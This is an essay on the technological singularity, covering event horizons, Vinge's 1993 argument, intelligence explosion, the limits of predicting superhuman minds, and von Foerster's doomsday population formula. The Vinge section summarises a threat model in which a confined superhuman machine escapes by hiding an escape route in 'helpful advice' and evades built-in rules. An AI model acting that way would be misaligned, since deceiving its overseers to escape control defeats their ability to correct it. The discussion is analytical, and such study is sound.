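# The singularity as an event horizon, and the loss of human agency

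## What a singularity and an event horizon are, and Vinge's original thesis

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which existing models of human affairs can no longer account for change. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Other writers use the word more loosely, for any change too large or too fast for people to follow. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, some of them think a version of it has already happened.

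The terms "singularity" and "event horizon" come from mathematics and the physics of black holes, and popular accounts often confuse them. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* reprints a press summary in which Vinge compares his turning point to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". In physics, the singularity lies inside the black hole, and the edge is the event horizon. The two have different properties, so an argument about history that relies on one cannot assume the properties of the other.

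### Singularities and event horizons in mathematics and physics

The function 1/x has a simple mathematical singularity at x = 0. Its value is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x approaches zero from above. As x approaches zero from below, the value falls without limit. The function is undefined at zero but defined for every other number.

A formula can have a singularity without anything in the world becoming infinite. For example, the speed of water leaving a hose equals the flow rate divided by the area of the opening. If the flow rate stayed constant as the nozzle closed, the speed would grow without limit. In a real hose, the flow rate drops as the nozzle closes and reaches zero when it shuts, so the assumption of constant flow fails before the speed can become infinite.

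Mathematicians also distinguish milder singularities from worse ones. Multiplying 1/x by x removes the singularity at zero. No power of x does the same for e^(1/x), which approaches zero from the left and infinity from the right. Mathematicians call the worse kind an essential singularity, a phrase that also appears in the earliest text on the idea of a singularity in history.

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a singularity is a breakdown of spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) explains the usual test, which is whether spacetime contains a path that a traveller could follow for only a finite time and that cannot be continued. Physicists apply this test only to a spacetime that is already as large as it can be, since otherwise the path might end only because part of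 the spacetime is missing from the model. They still disagree about how to define a singularity and what it means. Many take it as a sign that the theory is failing, while others consider it a real and very strange phenomenon. The historical idea has the same ambiguity, since a "singularity" in history might be an event or a defect in the forecaster's model.

An event horizon is a boundary between events. Light signals sent from outside a black hole's horizon can still escape to any distance. Things can fall in through the horizon, but no signal from inside ever gets out. *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) gives a more general definition, in which each observer's horizon separates the events that the observer can eventually observe from those the observer never can. This definition doesn't require a black hole. In empty space, a traveller at rest has no horizon, but a rocket that accelerates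 for ever has one, because light that sets out too late never catches up with it.

Leaving quantum effects aside, someone falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon, as Alex Nielsen notes in *Black Holes without Event Horizons* (2008). The standard formula for spacetime around a black hole divides by 1 − 2m/r, where m is the mass and r is the distance from the centre. At the horizon r equals 2m, so the divisor is zero and the formula breaks down. Nielsen rewrites the formula in coordinates that remain smooth across the horizon, which shows that the breakdown came from the original coordinates. No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre.

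A short blog post, *The event horizon is near*, uses this difference to correct the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the singularity in the 2000s. The post suggests that "event horizon" would suit Kurzweil's idea better, because a horizon hides what lies beyond it without anything becoming infinite, and because it always seems to lie further down to a person falling in. The post also claims that gravity tears apart anyone who comes near a horizon, but this is true only of small black holes. Gravity pulls harder on the nearer end of a body than on the farther end, and at the horizon the difference in pull is inversely proportional to the square of the black hole's mass. For a person two metres tall, it is roughly twenty million times Earth's gravity at ten solar masses, and around a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity at four million solar masses, about the mass of the black hole at the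 centre of the Milky Way.

The horizon's position depends on the whole of the future, because the horizon bounds the region from which nothing can *ever* escape. If more matter will fall into the black hole tomorrow, the horizon already lies further out today. *Singularities, black holes, and cosmic censorship* (2021) concludes that no local measurement can find it.

Nielsen illustrates this with a hollow shell of matter that collapses under its own weight around an observer at the centre. There is no gravitational field inside the shell. The observer sends out flashes of light, and the early ones escape through the shell while it is still wide. One flash meets the shell exactly as it shrinks through its critical radius, and neither that flash nor any later one escapes. The first trapped flash traces out the event horizon, which therefore began at the centre, in empty, flat space, before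 the shell arrived. Nielsen remarks that if a large enough shell were collapsing on us from far away, a horizon could be passing through us now. *New theoretical approaches to black holes* (2008) makes the same point about flat space and reports that such difficulties have led physicists to look for local definitions of a black hole. These definitions depend on what light rays are doing at a given place and time, and they usually give a good approximation of the event horizon. Only the horizon's exact position depends on the future, as *What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?* (2026) notes.

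The historical metaphor borrows the failure of description from the singularity, meaning that people's models of human affairs stop giving usable answers. It borrows two properties from the event horizon: people can't see past it, and they can't return after crossing it. But people never receive signals from the future and know it only by extrapolating from what they have seen, so a historical horizon could hide the future only by making extrapolation fail. The metaphor already takes that failure from the singularity, so the horizon adds only the one-way crossing.

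Most versions of the metaphor leave out that crossing an event horizon is uneventful and that the horizon's location depends on the future. Both points matter if someone claims that society has already passed the horizon. A lack of drama is no evidence against the claim, because the crossing would be uneventful anyway. But the claim is very hard to establish, since taken strictly it requires knowing everything that people will later do. A more modest version would have to rest on present signs, as the local definitions of black holes do, and would share their uncertainty.

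### Von Neumann, Good and the first use of the black hole image

In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician and computing pioneer, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend of 25 years about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He was paraphrasing, so the word "singularity" may be his own, and it is unclear whether either man meant "essential singularity" in its technical sense. The remark does not mention thinking machines or call the future unknowable.

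Ulam recalled that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his view of coming events by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known, and singularities can obstruct it. According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it never came. Ulam suspected that he had relied too much on formal game theory. An excellent forecaster can thus be badly wrong in a period that nobody would call singular, so failed forecasts alone are weak evidence of a singularity.

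The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He based the paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

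By Good's definition, the machine surpasses people at everything intellectual, including machine design, so at least one round of improvement follows. An explosion also requires each improvement to lead to enough others. Suppose that each one leads on average to *k* further improvements of the same size. The total is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …, which is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9, and then the process stops. The total grows without limit only if *k* stays at 1 or above. Good gave a reason to think that *k* is greater than zero, but his definition cannot settle whether it reaches 1, because that depends on how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find.

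Good was hopeful about the outcome. He opened his paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine soon. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vinge said in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus* that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reproduces that account, along with a passage from a short article he published in *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists the article as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that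 history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This comparison already mixed the two notions, because the singularity is at the centre of a black hole, while being closed to outside view is a property of the horizon.

In 1983, Vinge drew his evidence from his own trade, science fiction. He thought writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, they needed a nuclear war in between to stall progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. This is weak evidence, since it concerns what novelists find they can imagine, but it shows that Vinge then used "singularity" mainly to mean a limit on human understanding.

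### The argument of 1993

Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge turned the image into an argument. It begins with the creation of a superhuman mind, for which he lists four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
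- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge was more confident because there were several routes, any one of which would be enough. But he also said that the first three depend largely on better hardware, so if hardware stopped improving, three of the four would be delayed. He based his timing on the steady improvement of hardware too. To be more precise than "within thirty years", he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

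Vinge next argues that progress will become much faster once greater-than-human minds drive it, and he supports this with an analogy from evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each trial has to happen in the world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at far higher speed would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals. The analogy makes acceleration plausible for problems that thought can solve, but it is weaker where progress has to wait for a physical trial, such as growing a crop or testing a drug in patients.

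The acceleration then becomes a runaway, because faster progress includes creating still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter timescale. Vinge quotes Good's description of this loop but gives no rate for it and no estimate of how much each round would add. He writes that there "seems no reason" why progress would not include such creations, which puts the burden of proof on doubters. From the human point of view, the result would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

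The singularity itself comes last, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The idea is that people have built their models of human affairs for a world in which human minds are the source of all invention, and that world would be gone. Vinge does not say which models would have to go, but economics and political history are the obvious candidates, while physics would presumably survive. He admits that he can say little about the aftermath and has "only analogies" for it, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

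Vinge is more pessimistic than Good about control. He argues that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their output before using it. Vinge doubts this would work. He compares the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to open the door. He thinks rules built into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour unrestricted machines. He expects competition to defeat any ban on the technology too. He thinks people could still influence the outcome by setting the starting conditions, as a small push can start an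 avalanche, although nobody might know which push was the right one.

Vinge also described how the thesis could turn out false. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress might then level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate their increasingly complex work. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up", and the period would look like both a golden age and an end of progress. In a later outline, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he considered both soft and hard takeoffs and asked how long the transition would take.

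Vinge quotes Ulam's report but writes that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of "normal progress", whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhumanity, he argues, people would have a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. In the 2001 interview he allowed that both ideas involved an unknowable future, though this reads more into Ulam's sentence than it contains. He again said that the fundamental cause was the creation of something smarter than human. The original thesis therefore doesn't cover a society that merely loses track of its own technology, however confusing life there becomes.

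### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007, the word "singularity" referred to several different theses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a proponent of the intelligence explosion, sorted them into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date future inventions with fair precision |
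| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve intelligence can use the gain to improve it again | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

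Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast contradicts both the strong event horizon claim, which rules out all such predictions, and the strong explosion claim, which implies that progress would by then have left the old curve far behind. Those two claims do not fit together well either, since saying that a surge will continue up to the physical limits is a prediction about the time after the horizon.

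Vinge's 1993 essay uses the core ideas of all three schools, although Yudkowsky lists him as the advocate of the event horizon school. The essay opens with the acceleration of technology and relies on Good's loop for its runaway. Yudkowsky also credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity", but Ulam had used it in print in this connection in 1958, as Vinge himself pointed out. Vinge can claim the phrase "technological singularity" and the thesis that ties it to minds greater than human.

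Yudkowsky also says in his essay that a thesis needs premises and a conclusion, and that a definition supplies neither. He mentions an older proposal to define the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, and asks what would follow from that. The same question applies to much later writing on the subject, including any that calls the present an event horizon.

### Prediction, comprehension and control

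People who describe the singularity as a horizon usually make three claims about what happens beyond it: humans could not predict it, could not comprehend it even with the facts in front of them, and could not control it. Being unable to control it would be a loss of human agency, which is the capacity of people, alone or together, to form aims and make outcomes depend on their choices.

Vinge wrote variously about the limits of understanding, prediction and control. In 1983 he wrote that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". In 1993 he wrote that people would discard their models, which concerns prediction, and that the runaway would be beyond hope of control. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a collection of early predictions, he said he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". That could mean that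 nobody can foresee them or that nobody could understand them.

A black hole shows that someone can understand and predict an outcome without being able to control it. An astronaut who has fallen through the horizon of a simple, non-rotating black hole may understand general relativity perfectly and can calculate roughly how long they have left to live, but firing the rockets will not bring the ship back out. An observer outside receives no information from inside the horizon, yet may understand the physics there just as well.

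Prediction is also possible without understanding. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a collection from an online debate about Vinge's concept, one participant uses insects as an example. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids predators, so its inherited programming must contain a fairly detailed model of its surroundings, although it understands nothing in the human sense. Similarly, people who no longer understood anything about a world of superior minds might still have working rules for living in it.

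Control and comprehension are also separable. A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning can still prevent the operation by refusing it, as long as the surgeon respects the refusal. People can also lack control over something they understand, even when no superior mind is involved. Two states in an arms race may both understand the race and foresee its next step, yet neither may be able to stop it.

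## Why a greater intelligence would be hard to predict, and how far

The claim that nobody can foresee the world after superhuman minds appear rests on a short argument. Yudkowsky wrote it down in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the strong claim of the event horizon school. A summary on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, attributes much the same reasoning to Vinge. It has two premises and a conclusion:

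1. To know what a smarter mind will do, a person would have to be at least as smart.
2. Once smarter minds exist, what they do will shape the future.
3. So the future after their arrival is wholly unpredictable.

An example from chess supports the first premise. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a match. If an ordinary player could always predict Deep Blue's next move, that player could make the same moves against Kasparov and play as well as Deep Blue. Ordinary players can't play that well, so they can't always predict Deep Blue's moves.

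The premise is sound within limits. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI that Yudkowsky helped to create, restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence would play no better than a bright child, and the child could predict its moves well. A reader commenting on the entry adds that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's program on paper and predict every move. But Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, so someone checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The premise also applies only to exact and consistent prediction, since even a beginner can foresee a move when only one is legal. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have proved that nobody can "precisely and consistently"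 predict the specific actions that a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives (Yampolskiy, 2019).

The second premise is plausible if the new minds are powerful, and the argument fails only at the step to the conclusion. In the first premise, "what a smarter mind will do" means its particular actions, while the conclusion covers everything that results from them. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that a person who cannot foresee the actions cannot foresee their results either. Chess, the argument's own example, shows that this premise is false.

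### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Chess federations rate players with the Elo system, which counts a win as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. It estimates a player's average score per game from *D*, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

For equal players *D* is 0, the power of ten is 1 and the expected score is 0.5. For a player whose rating is 400 points higher, the power of ten is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points raises it to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The expected score does not separate wins from draws, so 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

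The stronger player's moves are much harder to predict than the result. Even if the weaker player could guess each move correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption, the chance of guessing every move in a forty-move game would be one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Yet the same player can predict a loss and usually be right. The result is hardest to predict when the players are equal and becomes easier to predict as the gap in strength widens, but the moves become no easier to guess.

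Each chess player handles some kinds of position better than others, and an Elo rating averages over the positions that usually arise. apriiori (2025), in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, quotes a story in which a character describes the reality behind a rating gap as "lots of small skill-difference arrows, not perfectly aligned". Forecasts based on ratings are therefore good for ordinary games but could fail badly in unusual ones. If the stronger player starts without a queen, the formula no longer applies, and with a large enough handicap even a perfect player loses.

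### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) examines how someone can be unable to predict a player's moves but still be confident about the result. He imagines a game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would predict the same move for either of them in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it leads him to expect the game to end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won. If Kasparov lost or drew, that would be evidence against the belief.

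His other example is a drive to the airport with a friend, through a city that the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction but is confident of arriving in time for the flight. This confidence requires believing that the driver wants to reach the airport, plans competently and knows the city well enough. The passenger doesn't need a map, or even to know where the journey starts.

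One reader replied that this isn't strange, since any control system behaves the same way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature stays steady because the system adjusts the heating as conditions change. The reply is right, and it supports the case against absolute unpredictability by showing that the same kind of forecast works even for a device with almost no intelligence.

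Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* later named this state of knowledge. Someone considering a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less confident of predicting its exact actions but more confident of the final outcome. The entry explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

It supports the idea with a thought experiment. At each turn of a game against Deep Blue, a human player assigns a probability to every legal move Deep Blue could make. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn the player has the same expectations of both machines, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

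RandomBlue is weak because small chances of a blunder add up. If the player cannot recognise every bad move, some of the probability will fall on bad moves. If that probability is 2 per cent per turn, RandomBlue has about a 55 per cent chance of making at least one serious mistake over forty turns, and one may be enough to lose to a competent opponent. It also has no plan that lasts from one move to the next.

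If RandomBlue plays a move that the player thought unlikely, the move is probably poor, and the player's prospects improve. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably has a strength that the player missed, because Deep Blue compared it with the alternatives and rated it highest. The forecast of the result therefore contains information that the move-by-move probabilities leave out, namely that Deep Blue selects its moves in order to win. Only a player with unlimited computing power could do without this information, by working out the result from the moves alone.

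A machine's unpredictable behavior doesn't show that it is smarter than people or that it will get its way. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) pointed out that the moves of an opponent who plays completely at random are also impossible to predict, yet that opponent will predictably lose. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a program that may surprise people because it searches options humans rarely consider, even though it is less competent than they are overall.

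### What the chess example takes for granted

Forecasting the result of a chess game depends on a known goal, fixed rules and a single opponent. If superhuman minds change the whole world, all three may be missing.

Knowing a machine's goal matters most for predicting what it will achieve. Suppose a machine is rated 800 points above its opponent and is equally good at winning games and at losing them on purpose. If the opponent knows that the machine is trying to win, the machine's expected score is 0.99. If the opponent thinks the machine is equally likely to be trying to lose, the expected score is half of 0.99 plus half of 0.01, which is 0.5. Knowing the machine's strength then no longer helps the opponent predict the result. Greater strength would not help either, since it would only make the machine better at achieving a goal that the opponent doesn't know.

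The rules of chess also list every possible ending in advance as a win, a loss or a draw. History has no such list, and a more capable mind may find an option that nobody had considered, as Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner does when it hides an escape plan in its "helpful advice". Cockroaches' inherited habits let them thrive alongside people, as Hal Finney noted in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, but those habits did not prepare them for the first insecticide.

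If several superhuman minds are each 800 Elo points stronger than any human, a human can safely predict losing to all of them. But the Elo formula is little help in predicting which of those minds will prevail, because when two are equally strong, each has an expected score of 0.5 against the other.

Another, less obvious requirement is evidence of skill. Elo ratings summarise past games, and Kasparov's reputation rested on a long record. The first mind of a new kind would have no such record, least of all for tasks nobody had yet attempted. An observer might have to infer its abilities from its design or from easier tasks, with much more room for error.

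### Forecasts without a known goal

Forecasters who don't know the goal can still look for things that hold for almost any goal. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied, as Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge said the commentators objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Hanson made the most detailed objections.

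Bostrom pointed out that the claim is strong because it means people lack knowledge of the world after the singularity and could not acquire any. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. This uncomfortable consequence does not prove the claim false. To refute it, Bostrom needed examples of things people could predict.

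The firmest limits on a greater intelligence come from physics. If present theories are right, no mind, however intelligent, will send a signal faster than light. There are also limits to what a superior mind could itself foresee. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after twelve bounces. At that rate, someone who knows the position to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces, and measuring it ten million times more precisely adds only ten more. A superintelligence could still steer the ball by nudging it as it went, so the limit applies much less to control than to prediction from a distance.

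A greater intelligence's need for resources may also be predictable, because almost any large project requires energy and matter, whatever its purpose. Observers may therefore be more certain of an agent's methods than of its goals. Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty gives the example of explorers who find an enormous alien machine. They could infer from its superconducting cables that its makers wanted to carry electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for.

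Bostrom combined these two kinds of constraint into a forecast. He wrote that a superintelligence would start a roughly spherical wave of colonisation that would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics limits the wave's speed, but the expansion also depends on the mind wanting more than it can find nearby, which is less certain. In his replies, Vinge suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible. A mind with an easily satisfied goal might not expand at all. The colonisation wave is a reasonable guess about many possible minds, but it does not follow from intelligence alone.

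We can use competition to forecast behaviour without knowing what any particular mind wants. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population grows by 2 per cent a year and the rest by 1 per cent. After about 466 years, the faster growers make up half the population, and after that they dominate it, even though nearly everyone at the start preferred slower growth. Hanson reasoned from this kind of selection, and cited one of his own papers as an example of using first principles to derive mathematical predictions about an important aspect of behaviour after the singularity. Bostrom similarly expected economic rationality to make competing agents partly predictable.

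Dan Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that Hanson's paper was well reasoned but started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the structure and motives of a superintelligence. Selection works only if many competitors pass on their traits and nobody stops the competition. A single dominant mind would not face selection, and neither would a group that could enforce an agreement to limit growth. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent competitors. The forecast is sound if its conditions hold, but relying on it requires predicting whether they will.

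Bostrom also made a bolder proposal, the track hypothesis. It holds that superintelligences will have technology advanced enough to make the world fit their values. People will create them and can influence those values, and only a fairly small number of values are likely to appeal to the most influential people of the time. Each of these defines a "track" that ends in the state of the world that best satisfies it, so forecasters have only a short list of final states to consider.

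The weak point in the argument is the step from the creators' values to the machine's. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake, which he allowed could happen. If such a mistake is likely, the short list of tracks no longer covers the possibilities, because an accidental goal could be almost anything. Vinge's doubts about building reliable rules into a superhuman machine bear directly on how likely it is. Bostrom also accepted that even someone who knew a machine would maximise pleasure might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would do that.

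Forecasters can assign probabilities only to possibilities they can conceive of, which is a harder problem for every forecast of this sort. Another reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* made this point against Hanson, using a quantity called Bayesian surprise, which measures how far a forecaster's probabilities lie from the actual ones. It is the average of log₂(actual probability / forecaster's probability) over all outcomes, weighted by their actual probabilities. Suppose that a machine is certain to take a particular action. The surprise is one bit if the forecaster gave that action a probability of one half, ten bits if one in 1,024, and infinite if zero. The reader argued that a superintelligence would use concepts that humans could not entertain, so forecasters would give some of its actions no probability at all. Forecasters can keep the surprise finite by reserving some probability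 for "something nobody has thought of", but this doesn't help them predict what that something will be.

### Vinge's own guesses

Vinge did not hold the absolute version consistently. In his 1993 essay, he writes that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable. But later in the essay he describes what lies behind the wall. He expects extremely high-bandwidth networking. Strongly superhuman minds will probably communicate at rates far beyond speech or writing, and they may copy and merge parts of themselves, or grow and shrink to suit the problem at hand. He even supposes that some niches would remain for human-level automation. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint with notes he added in 2003, keeps both the image of the wall and the advice that the best guesses come from thinking about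 strong superhumanity.

In his 1998 replies, he wrote that his intuition still supported the strong version of unknowability, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, but a vast unconscious organisation beneath it would supply extraordinarily good intuition. He also enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and thought that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow.

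He recalled suggesting that after the singularity, people might be able to attain any goal that they could state and whose success they could measure objectively. Like the forecast about Deep Blue, this predicts results but not methods. He then conceded that Michael Nielsen, another commentator, had given good examples of clear goals that would remain out of reach.

By September 1998, Vinge had reduced his thesis to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson had earlier complained that the word "unknowable" stopped people from thinking, and said he saw no sharp horizon, only a view that fades into a fog of possibilities. In a post that September, he wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally,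 and that it was hard to object much to "less understandable".

People could not reliably predict the particular actions of much more capable minds in any domain too complex for people to work out the best action themselves. How much else they could predict would depend on what they knew about those minds' aims and constraints. If they knew the aim and that nothing of similar strength opposed it, they might foresee the result but none of the steps. If they knew only the laws of physics, they could rule out some futures but could not tell which of the rest would happen.

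Hanson's remaining disagreement with Vinge was about speed. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology. Vinge thought this change would probably take only a few years once superhuman machines existed, but Hanson thought Vinge had still not given an adequate argument for that.

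## Why accelerating change produces dates at which formulas break down

Some writers have tried to date the singularity by fitting a formula to past growth and finding the year in which its value becomes infinite. This method requires no assumption about superhuman minds. Its best-known result, from 1960, concerns the world's population.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity *N* grows exponentially if it always grows by the same percentage per year. If *r* is that rate, then

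dN/dt = rN, which gives N = N₀e^(rt)

where N₀ is the starting value. At 1 per cent a year, *N* doubles about every 69 years. Every later doubling takes another 69 years, so *N* is finite at every date.

In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate is itself proportional to *N*:

dN/dt = kN²

The easiest way to solve this equation is to follow 1/N instead of *N*. The rate of change of 1/N is −(dN/dt)/N², which here equals −k. So 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date t*. Writing *C* for 1/k,

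N = C/(t* − t)

*N* becomes infinite at t*, and it doubles whenever the time left before t* halves. With 100 years left, it is growing at 1 per cent a year. It doubles after 50 years, then after another 25, then after another 12.5. The tenth doubling ends about five weeks before t*, when *N* is 1,024 times its starting value. A quantity growing at a constant 1 per cent a year would have grown only 2.7-fold by then.

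Ed Felten, a computer scientist, pointed out in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a literal singularity needs doubling times that shrink to zero. They must also shrink fast enough. If successive doublings take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and *N* never becomes infinite. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and *N* becomes infinite at the end of them.

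If growth follows dN/dt = kN^(1+ε), any ε above zero makes N infinite at a finite date. The time left is 1/(εg), where *g* is the present growth rate. At 2 per cent a year, the date is 50 years away if ε is 1 and 500 years away if ε is 0.1. If ε is zero, growth is exponential and N never becomes infinite. A forecaster therefore needs an accurate value of ε to predict the date, but ε is hard to measure from a short or noisy record.

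Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the post. He wrote that economic output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that almost every measure of human output had accelerated over longer periods. Population growth had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1 per cent. Christiano agreed that limits would eventually stop the acceleration, but asked whether growth could first reach 10 or even 100 per cent a year, which he thought most people would count as a singularity.

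### The population forecast of 1960

In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. This assumption leads to the logistic curve, or S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off.

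Von Foerster and his students accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate well. But they argued that because people can form coalitions, a well-connected humanity would act like a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better technology and better protection from hazards, so the growth rate would rise with the population. They made the rate proportional to a power of *N* and used historical data to find the exponent.

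They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed merely to repeat another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7 per cent. The exponent of 0.99 is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the data could not single out a day. The fraction 0.87 does fall in mid-November, and according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), von Foerster chose the 13th partly because it was his birthday.

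The paper claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It also reported that the formula, run backwards, gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, and explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. The same caution applies near the predicted date, because cooperation cannot produce an infinite population on a finite planet.

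In the paper's scenario, technology keeps everyone fed, and humanity's great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". To prevent this, the authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for keeping births equal to deaths. It would have to halve the 1960 birth rate and reduce the average family to slightly more than two children.

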